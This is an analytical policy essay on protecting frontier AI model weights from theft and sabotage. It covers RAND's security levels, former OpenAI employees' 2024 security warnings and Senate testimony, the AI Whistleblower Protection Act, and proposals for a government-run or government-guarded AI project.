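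Time is the other constraint. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is consistent with RAND's five-year estimate from 2024. But Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028, so the defence could be ready only after the models it is meant to protect exist.

None of these researchers estimates how much SL5 would slow research, but their requirements give some idea. Even at SL3, many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work would break the rules, because they need full access to the weights. At SL4, RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict security review, so the developer would have to secure it at great effort or build its own. The developer would also need a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto decisions about products and offices.

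SL5 might change how companies train models. Developers may want to spread a training run across several data centres, but the draft confines each weight enclave to one building and requires large data transfers between enclaves to use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make training across distant sites infeasible. They offer one speculative workaround, having couriers carry updates between the sites each day.

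The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such sacrifices were necessary. Some thought limits on data leaving the system would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and do severe harm. More selective access could ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run approved experiments on a model does not always need to read its weights.

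To limit the burden on current research, the Task Force proposes that developers prepare now and impose the full restrictions only when they need them. But switching to SL5 later would not protect secrets that spies had already stolen, and a company in a close race will be tempted to delay the switch for the same reason it underinvests in security now. A government could remove that temptation by deciding when every developer must switch, which would require enforceable rules.

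### Who uses the scale

Companies have adopted the levels selectively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, which aims for protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" against several kinds of misuse. The company says it is following RAND's goals and principles, but it leaves out the list of concrete measures, which outsiders could check more easily.

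In one passage of the same policy, Google DeepMind argues that, given AI-assisted cyber-defence and society's ability to adapt, the benefits of levels above SL2 probably do not justify the harm to innovation. It recommends SL4 for models that could automate machine-learning research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. This is one of the most direct statements from a developer in support of the case for common rules, although the company does not ask for a law.

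Advocates use the numbers when they address governments. In 2025, for example, IAPS asked the United States for SL4 and SL5 standards. Governments have been more inclined to borrow the idea behind the levels than the numbers themselves. The Biden order could not have cited the scale, which was not yet finished. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers state which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, which is how RAND defines a level, but it does not oblige them to meet any of the five. A legislator who wanted to go further would have to decide whether the law should require RAND's measures or its goals. An inspector can verify the measures, but they will go out of date quickly. The goals will last longer, but nobody can fully test whether a developer has met them.

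## Former OpenAI employees' warnings in 2024 and how policymakers received them

RAND's researchers learned about weak defences in private interviews, so their report described what good protection requires without showing how any particular developer fell short. In 2024, former OpenAI employees began to describe that company's security weaknesses in public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, described them in June, and William Saunders, who had resigned, did so under oath in September. Members of Congress responded with letters, a hearing and a bill to protect whistleblowers, but none of these required developers to guard their models better.

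### The breach, the memo and the dismissal

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so no model weights were taken. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, in a report that The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The reporter relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

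OpenAI executives told staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed the culprit was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the company had decided by itself that a theft of AI research did not threaten national security, and officials had no chance to check that judgment.

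Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast on 4 June 2024, he said he had written an internal memo the year before about the risk that foreign actors would steal model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He thought the company's protection against this was "egregiously insufficient". The colleagues and managers who saw it mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, management was very unhappy, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said an HR officer told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

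The Times identified this incident as the early-2023 breach, but the dates don't fit easily. Aschenbrenner said he lost his job just before his "cliff", the date on which a new employee first earns shares, usually after a year. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, so he probably joined around the spring of 2023, after the breach, and could hardly have written a memo there several weeks before it. He may have been counting from the day he heard about the breach, or he may have meant a different incident.

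Aschenbrenner's dismissal followed an interview with a company lawyer. He said the lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how much security advanced AI would need, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling on the board to resign.

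OpenAI told its staff that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at OpenAI. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it. When he asked what was confidential in the version he shared, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He said OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about whom he had shared the document with, and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders.

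Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree most directly about whether the memo led to his firing. Aschenbrenner said the company told him it would have only warned him over the other matters if it had not already warned him over the memo. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his account in June, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment at the time. In July, a spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns but "this did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

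These statements conflict less than they seem to. Even by Aschenbrenner's own account, OpenAI's formal complaint was about the document he had shared, and the memo made the penalty heavier. The company could sincerely deny punishing him for his security concerns if it believed it had punished him for bypassing his managers. That would still be a poor defence, because he had gone to the board, whose job was to supervise those managers. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly sympathised with Aschenbrenner but warned that his was only one side of the story. Press accounts rely on what each side has said, not on the memo or the HR warning itself.

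### The security argument of "Situational Awareness"

On the day of the podcast, Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, a 165-page essay that predicts AGI by about 2027. Its security chapter makes separate arguments about algorithmic secrets and model weights, with a different deadline for each.

He thought algorithmic secrets were the more urgent problem. Unless security improved, he warned, American developers would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China "in the next 12-24 months", or by June 2026. Thieves would hardly need to hack anything, he wrote, because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Some of them talked about the secrets at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese company could hire others.

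To estimate the damage from leaks, he assumed that better algorithms make computing power go about three times as far each year, close to the historical rate. A lead of several years could then be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold, so a leak of one year's methods would cancel the controls' effect. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that Chinese researchers would not discover the same methods themselves.

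Aschenbrenner set a later deadline for securing model weights. He conceded that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not help China much. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models began to improve each other quickly. China could use the copy to start its own rapid improvement, and the United States would lose its lead. Both countries would then race ahead and skip safety work. He also warned that North Korea, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups might steal weights or benefit from their theft. Since strong protection for weights would take years to build, he wanted the work to begin at once.

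Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence was solid. He cited the American indictment of a Google employee accused of stealing AI code for use in China. According to prosecutors, the man pasted source code into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, yet this simple method had avoided immediate detection. He also noted that Google DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale. His quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen was much weaker evidence, because Andreessen said he was only assuming that China was downloading all American AI research every night.

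Aschenbrenner proposed improving security in two stages. Developers could quickly adopt the habits of secretive trading firms, which protect valuable methods that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation. Later they would need isolated data centres guarded like military bases, security clearances for researchers, secure rooms to work in, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body. He wanted the same protection for the computers that run finished models, since they also hold the weights. He thought this level of protection was possible only with government help, and he expected the state eventually to lead AGI development.

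Aschenbrenner also answered the complaint that security would slow American research. A single company might suffer badly if it slowed by 10 per cent while its rivals did not, but he argued that the country would do better to keep 90 per cent of its progress to itself than to share all of it with China. His comparison assumes that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them. If instead 30 per cent of research leaks now and 20 per cent would leak with the measures, the United States would keep 72 per cent of its original progress exclusive rather than 70, a very small gain for a lot of disruption. Aschenbrenner offered no measurement of either the slowdown or the leakage.

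His historical example has a similar weakness, since secrecy mattered a great deal in it only because the rival also made a mistake. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and, with no published figure to check his result against, helped send the German project towards heavy water.

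His deadline for algorithmic secrets has passed. It is hard to say whether he was right, because a competitor who overhears an idea removes nothing from the victim's computers and has good reason to keep quiet about its source.

### The right-to-warn letter

Also on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

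The signatories did not mention the theft of models. They argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about the risks of their systems and "the adequacy of their protective measures", and had little obligation to share it. Employees could inform the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help, since they mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

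- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money an employee has earned
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

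Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had resigned from OpenAI that April, gave up a claim to nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Aschenbrenner said he too had refused to sign an agreement in exchange for close to $1 million in shares that he had not yet earned.

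Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, supported some protection for whistleblowers but objected that the letter's last commitment gave safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He argued that confidential information from a frontier developer could be dangerous, and that leaks would damage the trust that let employees discuss risks openly. The letter partly addresses his objection, because it told staff to avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and to use an adequate internal process once one existed. But until then each employee would decide what to publish, and someone trying to expose a security weakness could reveal it to thieves. Private reports to officials avoid most of this danger.

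### Saunders and Toner before the Senate

Saunders, who had signed the letter, raised its concerns on 17 September 2024 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became superalignment, and had resigned that February.

Saunders (2024) said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for "long periods of time" OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is the most specific public claim about lab security that any of the former employees made. He did not say when the vulnerabilities existed, how they worked, whether the company had fixed them or whether anyone had used them. The number of engineers he described is well above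 the 50 restricted researcher accounts in RAND's SL3 example.

Under questioning, Saunders said OpenAI had tolerated this because it had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they gave researchers extra work or slowed them down (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He also warned that a foreign government might steal a system before its developers understood how dangerous it was, leaving two countries in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use it.

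The other witness from OpenAI was Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had sat on the company's board from 2021 until November 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that serving on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked for an example, she cited public reports that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a joint safety board. She made no claim about stolen models or OpenAI's security, and her written testimony does not mention Aschenbrenner's memo, although she was on the board for part of his time at the company.

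Neither Toner nor Saunders proposed a minimum security standard at the hearing. The proposal closest to a lab security measure was Toner's request that Congress write into law the Commerce Department's draft reporting rule, which covered the protection of weights. A statute would have survived the revocation of Biden's order four months later. Although Saunders was alarmed about theft, he asked for outside testing, an independent oversight body, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

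The former employees mixed what they had seen with what they expected, and the two deserve different weight.

| Claim | Who made it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders | Direct knowledge, given under oath but without technical detail |
| OpenAI put research speed before security | Saunders and Aschenbrenner | Direct experience, and a judgement about the company's priorities |
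| The memo contributed to a dismissal | Aschenbrenner | What he says OpenAI told him; the company denies it |
| China would obtain key AGI methods by June 2026 | Aschenbrenner | Forecast |
| AI could become catastrophically dangerous within about three years | Saunders | Personal estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance |

Aschenbrenner and Saunders agree about OpenAI's priorities, which strengthens both accounts, though less than if they had worked in different parts of the company. Their team was in dispute with management, which Aschenbrenner says had broken a public promise to give the team 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. The Times's sources support them on another point, that someone outside the company had obtained information about its research.

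### A dismissed employee, China and a hedge fund

Critics have given several reasons to discount Aschenbrenner. He had just lost his job, and some former colleagues remembered him as abrasive. Goldman (2025) also reported, in a *Fortune* profile, an allegation that bears on his own discretion. Two people said they had heard him tell the head of another AI company at a party how many specialised chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the other man both denied that the conversation took place.

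Any grievance he has is a good reason to doubt his account of the dismissal, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. It is a weaker reason to doubt his view of the company's security, because he put that in a memo while he still worked there and, by his own account, had managers' approval. It also doesn't apply to Saunders in the same way, because he left voluntarily and faced penalties if he lied to the Senate.

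The argument about China is harder to settle. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to manage the risks. US and California law also bar OpenAI from refusing to hire people because of their nationality. Aschenbrenner did not propose banning foreign staff, but his plan to give researchers security clearances could exclude many of the people who build these systems, because US clearances are normally open only to citizens.

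Toner told the senators that companies used the threat of falling behind China as an all-purpose excuse to avoid rules. She said Chinese developers faced economic trouble and heavy regulation, and were "far from being poised to overtake the United States". Her evidence weakens Aschenbrenner's picture of a desperate race, but it doesn't remove the danger of theft, because a country that is behind has more to gain from stealing a model than one that is ahead. Like Toner, Aschenbrenner rejected the view that competition with China is a reason to leave AI companies alone.

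Others doubted that the models were worth much to an enemy. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that theft of its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful, though it might speed up a bad actor later. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, and Aschenbrenner had said much the same about GPT-4. The reassurance no longer held by 2026, when Anthropic itself considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities.

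When the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on its thesis, as Lawfare noted in a critical review. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and Goldman reported that it had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. It bought shares in chip, power and data-centre companies, which benefit when investors expect rapid AI progress. Some safety researchers thought he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch and encouraged a race with China. His friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, replied that Aschenbrenner was using the fund to win credibility by backing his beliefs with his own money.

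The fund gives him an interest in persuading people that AGI is near, but much less of an interest in exaggerating how weak the companies' security is, since he argues that fixing it would slow their research. He also wrote the memo before he started the fund, although some former colleagues suspected that he had begun planning the fund while at OpenAI. Readers can therefore be suspicious of his predicted dates for AGI and still take his complaint about security seriously.

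### What officials did with the warnings

Policymakers responded most clearly through letters. In July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, demanded that OpenAI provide information about its safety practices and employee agreements by 13 August. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) traced the inquiry to allegations that OpenAI had restricted whistleblowers and a Washington Post report that it had rushed its safety tests. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent Altman a separate letter citing the New York Times's June article on the insiders' warning. Such letters can embarrass a company into answering but impose no lasting obligations.

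The September hearing was senators' best chance to ask about the danger of theft, but they largely did not take it. Blumenthal read out a statement in which Jan Leike, a former head of the superalignment team, listed security among the subjects OpenAI had neglected. Saunders replied that developers would have to "nail security" before they built systems that could help novices make biological weapons. No senator asked him which weaknesses had exposed GPT-4 to theft or whether OpenAI had fixed them. They asked instead about election deepfakes, sexual images of children, privacy, journalists' pay and the government's technical expertise, probably because these problems were already affecting voters and families.

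Blumenthal and Hawley had a draft framework for AI law, with licences for high-risk developers and an independent regulator. Saunders and Toner both praised it, but it predated their testimony, so their evidence could only add support for it.

The essay was widely read in Washington, but its effect there is harder to trace. Goldman reported that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might build superintelligence securely, cites it. Bullock (2025) also cites it in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, and credits Aschenbrenner with pointing out the problem that the plan's passage on lab security addresses. That is a policy analyst's reading of the plan, and it doesn't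 establish where the White House got the idea. RAND and others had been making the same case to officials since 2023.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI in its 2024 report. Aschenbrenner had compared AI with the atomic bomb several months earlier, but the comparison was common, and the timing alone does little to show that he influenced the commission.

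OpenAI itself created a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to both the committee and the board. The Star reported these steps without linking them to the memo, and Knight said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. The appointment brought the board the kind of expertise Aschenbrenner had found lacking at the company. Neither step gave outsiders a way to check whether the weaknesses Saunders described remained. The evidence that the warnings had influence is much stronger for employee agreements, where OpenAI changed its position after former staff complained publicly.

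### The whistleblower bill

The most substantial proposal came from Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee. On 15 May 2025 he and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). They included Schatz, who had led the letter to OpenAI, and Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, who had all taken part in the September hearing.

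The bill would forbid employers from punishing current or former staff and contractors for reporting an "AI security vulnerability". The U.S. Senate text defines this as a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means, which is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner and Saunders described. The bill would also protect reports of federal law violations and of substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would therefore not have to show that the company had done something illegal, which addresses the main legal complaint in the right-to-warn letter.

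A worker could report to Congress, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a supervisor or someone else at the company with the power to act. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it didn't reach a decision within 180 days, go to federal court. A successful claimant would get the job back, double the lost pay, and damages. No employment contract could waive these rights.

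The bill's rules of proof might have helped Aschenbrenner. They come from a law that protects aviation workers, and require an employee to show only that a report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. If OpenAI really told Aschenbrenner that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, that could meet his part of the test. A court would still have to decide whether board members count as people "working for the employer". The bill would not have protected him for sharing the other document with outside researchers, nor would it have covered the public disclosures that the letter's signatories wanted as a last resort.

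Grassley gave a narrower reason for the bill than the fear of theft. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his Senate office, said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged staff from speaking to the government. Kokotajlo and Saunders had publicly made the same complaint. Together with the senators' earlier involvement, this makes a strong case that the 2024 warnings shaped the bill, although its text mentions none of them.

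The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support but has not come to a vote. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups urged the chairman of the health and labour committee, which controls the bill, to back it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to that committee on the day it was introduced. On 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of the AI measures it follows as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which does not cover whistleblowers.

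Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act also want to widen it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill met most of the requirements of a strong law but might not protect outside evaluators who test frontier models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws, some of which have their own whistleblower clauses. Sayidali and colleagues cited a newer dispute at OpenAI to show why the subject was still urgent. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and she rejected its stated reason.

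The bill would impose no security duty on companies, not even a duty to disclose, so a developer could still leave its weights poorly guarded. The bill would not reach any of the five steps by itself. Employees like Saunders could more safely tell officials about a weakness, but those officials would need some other power to make the company fix it.

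## Proposals for a government-run or government-guarded AI project

Some advocates want the government to run the most advanced AI development, or at least guard it, because they doubt that any private company can stop a determined state. This goes beyond the fifth step, an enforceable security requirement, which works only if companies are able to meet it. Here the government would provide the protection itself.

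### From licences to a national project

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm founded the year before. Gladstone consulted more than 200 people in government, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI companies, and published the result in March 2024. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that poor security could let an adversary steal the most advanced AI systems from American developers and use them against the United States.

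They proposed that the executive branch first impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on the AI supply chain. For the longer term, Congress would create a regulator with the power to license AI development, backed by criminal and civil liability, but private companies would still do the developing.

Harris and colleagues measured the safety margin by "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. Their example rules aimed for a breakout time of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4. Someone who stole the weights would not need that time, so the scheme would work only if developers also kept their weights secure.

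The State Department attached a disclaimer saying that the authors' views were not those of the department or the government. Commissioning the work is therefore evidence that officials wanted advice on the danger, but not that they accepted the advice.

Some insiders thought the advice did not go far enough. In their 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote that a researcher took Jeremie aside during a tour of an AI company and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier research. They said the researcher was not the only one to ask for this.

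Aschenbrenner argued publicly for a government project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to determine which country was militarily stronger. He therefore expected stealing it to become the top priority of Chinese intelligence, and thought it "probably impossible for a private company" to defend itself well enough. Researchers would have to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, in addition to the clearances and secure rooms he proposed elsewhere in the essay, and the government would have to guard the data centres. He thought security alone justified a government project, but he also wanted the government rather than a chief executive to command such a weapon.

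He expected an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than formal nationalisation. He imagined the leading developers "voluntarily" merging into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. He offered this mainly as a prediction, and thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies might trigger it. In December 2026, near the start of that period, the leading developers were still rival private companies.

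Developers may need the state's help without needing a state project. Private defence contractors already hold classified information under government security rules, as Aschenbrenner's own comparison with Boeing implies. Government control also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies, most famously the physicist Klaus Fuchs, got bomb designs out of the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would handle the safety decisions well, but he thought startups would do worse.

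### The commission's call for a race

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" that would give the project's orders priority with suppliers.

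The commission recommended "racing to and acquiring" AGI but did not give lab security as a reason. The recommendation did not mention stolen models, spies or guarded facilities. Among the summary's findings on AI, the closest to lab security is a warning that China could gain access to computing power abroad through cloud services, which is a different problem from model theft. The chapter behind those findings, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens with the advantages of moving first.

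Gladstone nevertheless counted the recommendation among "growing calls for deeper government involvement in securing frontier AI research". That is too generous, because the commission did not ask for security conditions on the money, and funding faster development without them would give spies more to steal. Congress could write such conditions into the contracts, much as Matheny had suggested for the Pentagon in 2023.

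### What Gladstone found in 2025

The two Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, most of them anonymous, for *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025. The specialists included former special forces operators, intelligence officers and staff of AI companies. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with some of the special forces operators. The Harrises looked closely at sabotage, which RAND's security levels leave out, and redacted many details that might help an attacker.

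| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for at least six months | A former special forces operator priced the attack, and the site's security lead estimated the repair time |
| Data centres depend on Chinese-made power equipment, and one Taiwanese firm makes 70 per cent of the chips that monitor servers | Interviews with data-centre builders, and some public reporting |
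| Reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings | One unnamed security expert; several others agreed about the buildings |
| Signals leaking from hardware might let a state copy the weights themselves | Redacted evidence, and a demonstration that recovered a small model's architecture but not its weights |
| OpenAI left two flaws open for months that together exposed its most valuable model's weights | One former OpenAI researcher |
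| China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer | The judgement of a former defence official, with support from other unnamed sources |

The finding that the data centre could be attacked cheaply is among the better supported, because one estimate came from someone with experience of such operations and the other from the person responsible for the site. But it concerns only one data centre, and readers cannot judge the method because it has been withheld. Protection would reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which a company could pay without a national project once it was told about the danger.

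Gladstone also found that data-centre operators mostly follow whatever security terms are in their customers' contracts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres.

The evidence that China has penetrated every developer is much weaker. Gladstone also repeated an allegation from company insiders that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Its public examples were phishing emails to OpenAI staff, trade secrets stolen from Google and a cryptographic key stolen from Microsoft. These show that Chinese hackers and spies target the industry, but none involves the weights of a frontier model.

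Gladstone's story about OpenAI's flaws closely resembles Saunders's testimony to the Senate. Gladstone's source is anonymous and may be Saunders, so the two accounts don't clearly confirm each other.

The paper also argues that sabotage can lead to theft. If an attack destroys a secure data centre during a race, the developer must either stop work or move to a less secure site, where its weights are easier to steal. The paper credits Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, with pointing out that a country not in a race can instead keep its weights safe and wait for repairs.

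### Government as guard

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* noted that Gladstone argued neither for nor against a national project. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Gladstone interviewed, including some government officials, thought the government would run one poorly from day to day. *America's Superintelligence Project* therefore gives government a narrower role. Companies would do the development, the Energy Department would probably supervise, and officials would closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

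The scale of spending on AI is also a reason to keep private investors involved. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Gladstone thought private investors should keep paying for more capable models in return for some of the profits, while the government paid for the security and oversight that investors neglect.

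Some of its recommendations do not require a national project. It recommended that the government send developers regular threat intelligence, that the National Security Agency help them with cybersecurity, and that people with experience of sabotage test data-centre designs before construction.

Vetting staff would be harder. A senior researcher at one frontier developer told Gladstone that well over half of the developer's researchers were born abroad, and many were Chinese nationals. Former officials said Chinese intelligence also pressures American citizens of Chinese descent, often through relatives in China. Gladstone acknowledged that the Constitution would limit the response and that strict vetting would make the project lose talent. It proposed faster background checks by private firms, and an executive order letting developers dismiss staff based on the results without facing lawsuits.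 Developers could easily use that power against a worker who complains about security. Gladstone separately called for strong whistleblower protection, which would have to cover such dismissals to be of much use.

### Provoking rivals and concentrating power

The best-known objection from within the AI safety field came in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They opposed a government-backed push for AGI in the style of the Manhattan Project (Fortune, 2025). They argued that if one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, using methods that ranged from covert hacking to strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks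 told Lawfare that racing ahead was a fragile strategy because neither the United States nor China could assume it would have a substantial lead.

Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They repeated that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They thought the right stabilising measures could keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war.

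Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect model weights, chiefly to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Protection against a rival superpower fits their theory less well. If the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, a facility that no foreign state could watch or reach would weaken that deterrent. Their argument therefore supports defences against criminals and terrorists more clearly than SL5.

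Gladstone answers that the technology itself provokes rivals, so China would have as much reason to sabotage a private company as a national project. That is a reasonable defence of guarding the companies. But Gladstone also thought a national project could succeed only if it attacked rival AI projects from the start, which would give China another reason to strike. The United States couldn't build one secretly either, since everyone Gladstone asked agreed that a project on this scale would use too much energy to hide. The objection is therefore strong against the commission's proposed race and Gladstone's offensive plans, but much weaker against more secure buildings and background checks at existing companies.

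Both supporters and opponents of a government project worry about concentrated power. Aschenbrenner feared that chief executives who alone controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government. He trusted the courts, Congress and military tradition to restrain officials better than a company board would restrain a chief executive, and he wanted the Senate to confirm the project's leaders. The Harrises were less confident in those institutions and warned that a political appointee serving for four years might end up with more power than any leader in history.

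Keeping spies out of the project means letting very few people know what it is doing, which makes those few harder for anyone else to supervise. *America's Superintelligence Project* suggests borrowing from the rules for nuclear weapons by having several leaders approve major decisions, but it does not specify how many would have to agree or on which decisions. Any such system would need to be in place before the project produced anything dangerous, since its leaders would have little reason to accept new limits afterwards.

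### What two administrations did

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration adopted the full demand. In his October 2024 memorandum, Biden promised developers the kind of threat information Gladstone wanted, but left development and physical protection to the companies. In April 2025, Gladstone wrote that developers were still not receiving regular updates. Trump had been president for about three months by then, so the failure can't be attributed to one administration.

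Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the private sector the leading role in AI development. It also backed high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, and so supported government protection only for the government's own use of AI. IAPS welcomed the data centre proposal and called for urgent research into secure hardware.

The administration also encouraged the Energy Department's national laboratories, which built the atomic bomb, to work with frontier developers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warned that these partnerships make any theft more damaging and give hackers more ways in, especially where the partners' security practices differ. Through the partnerships, companies work with the department that Gladstone thought should supervise a national project, but the department is not in charge of the companies' security.

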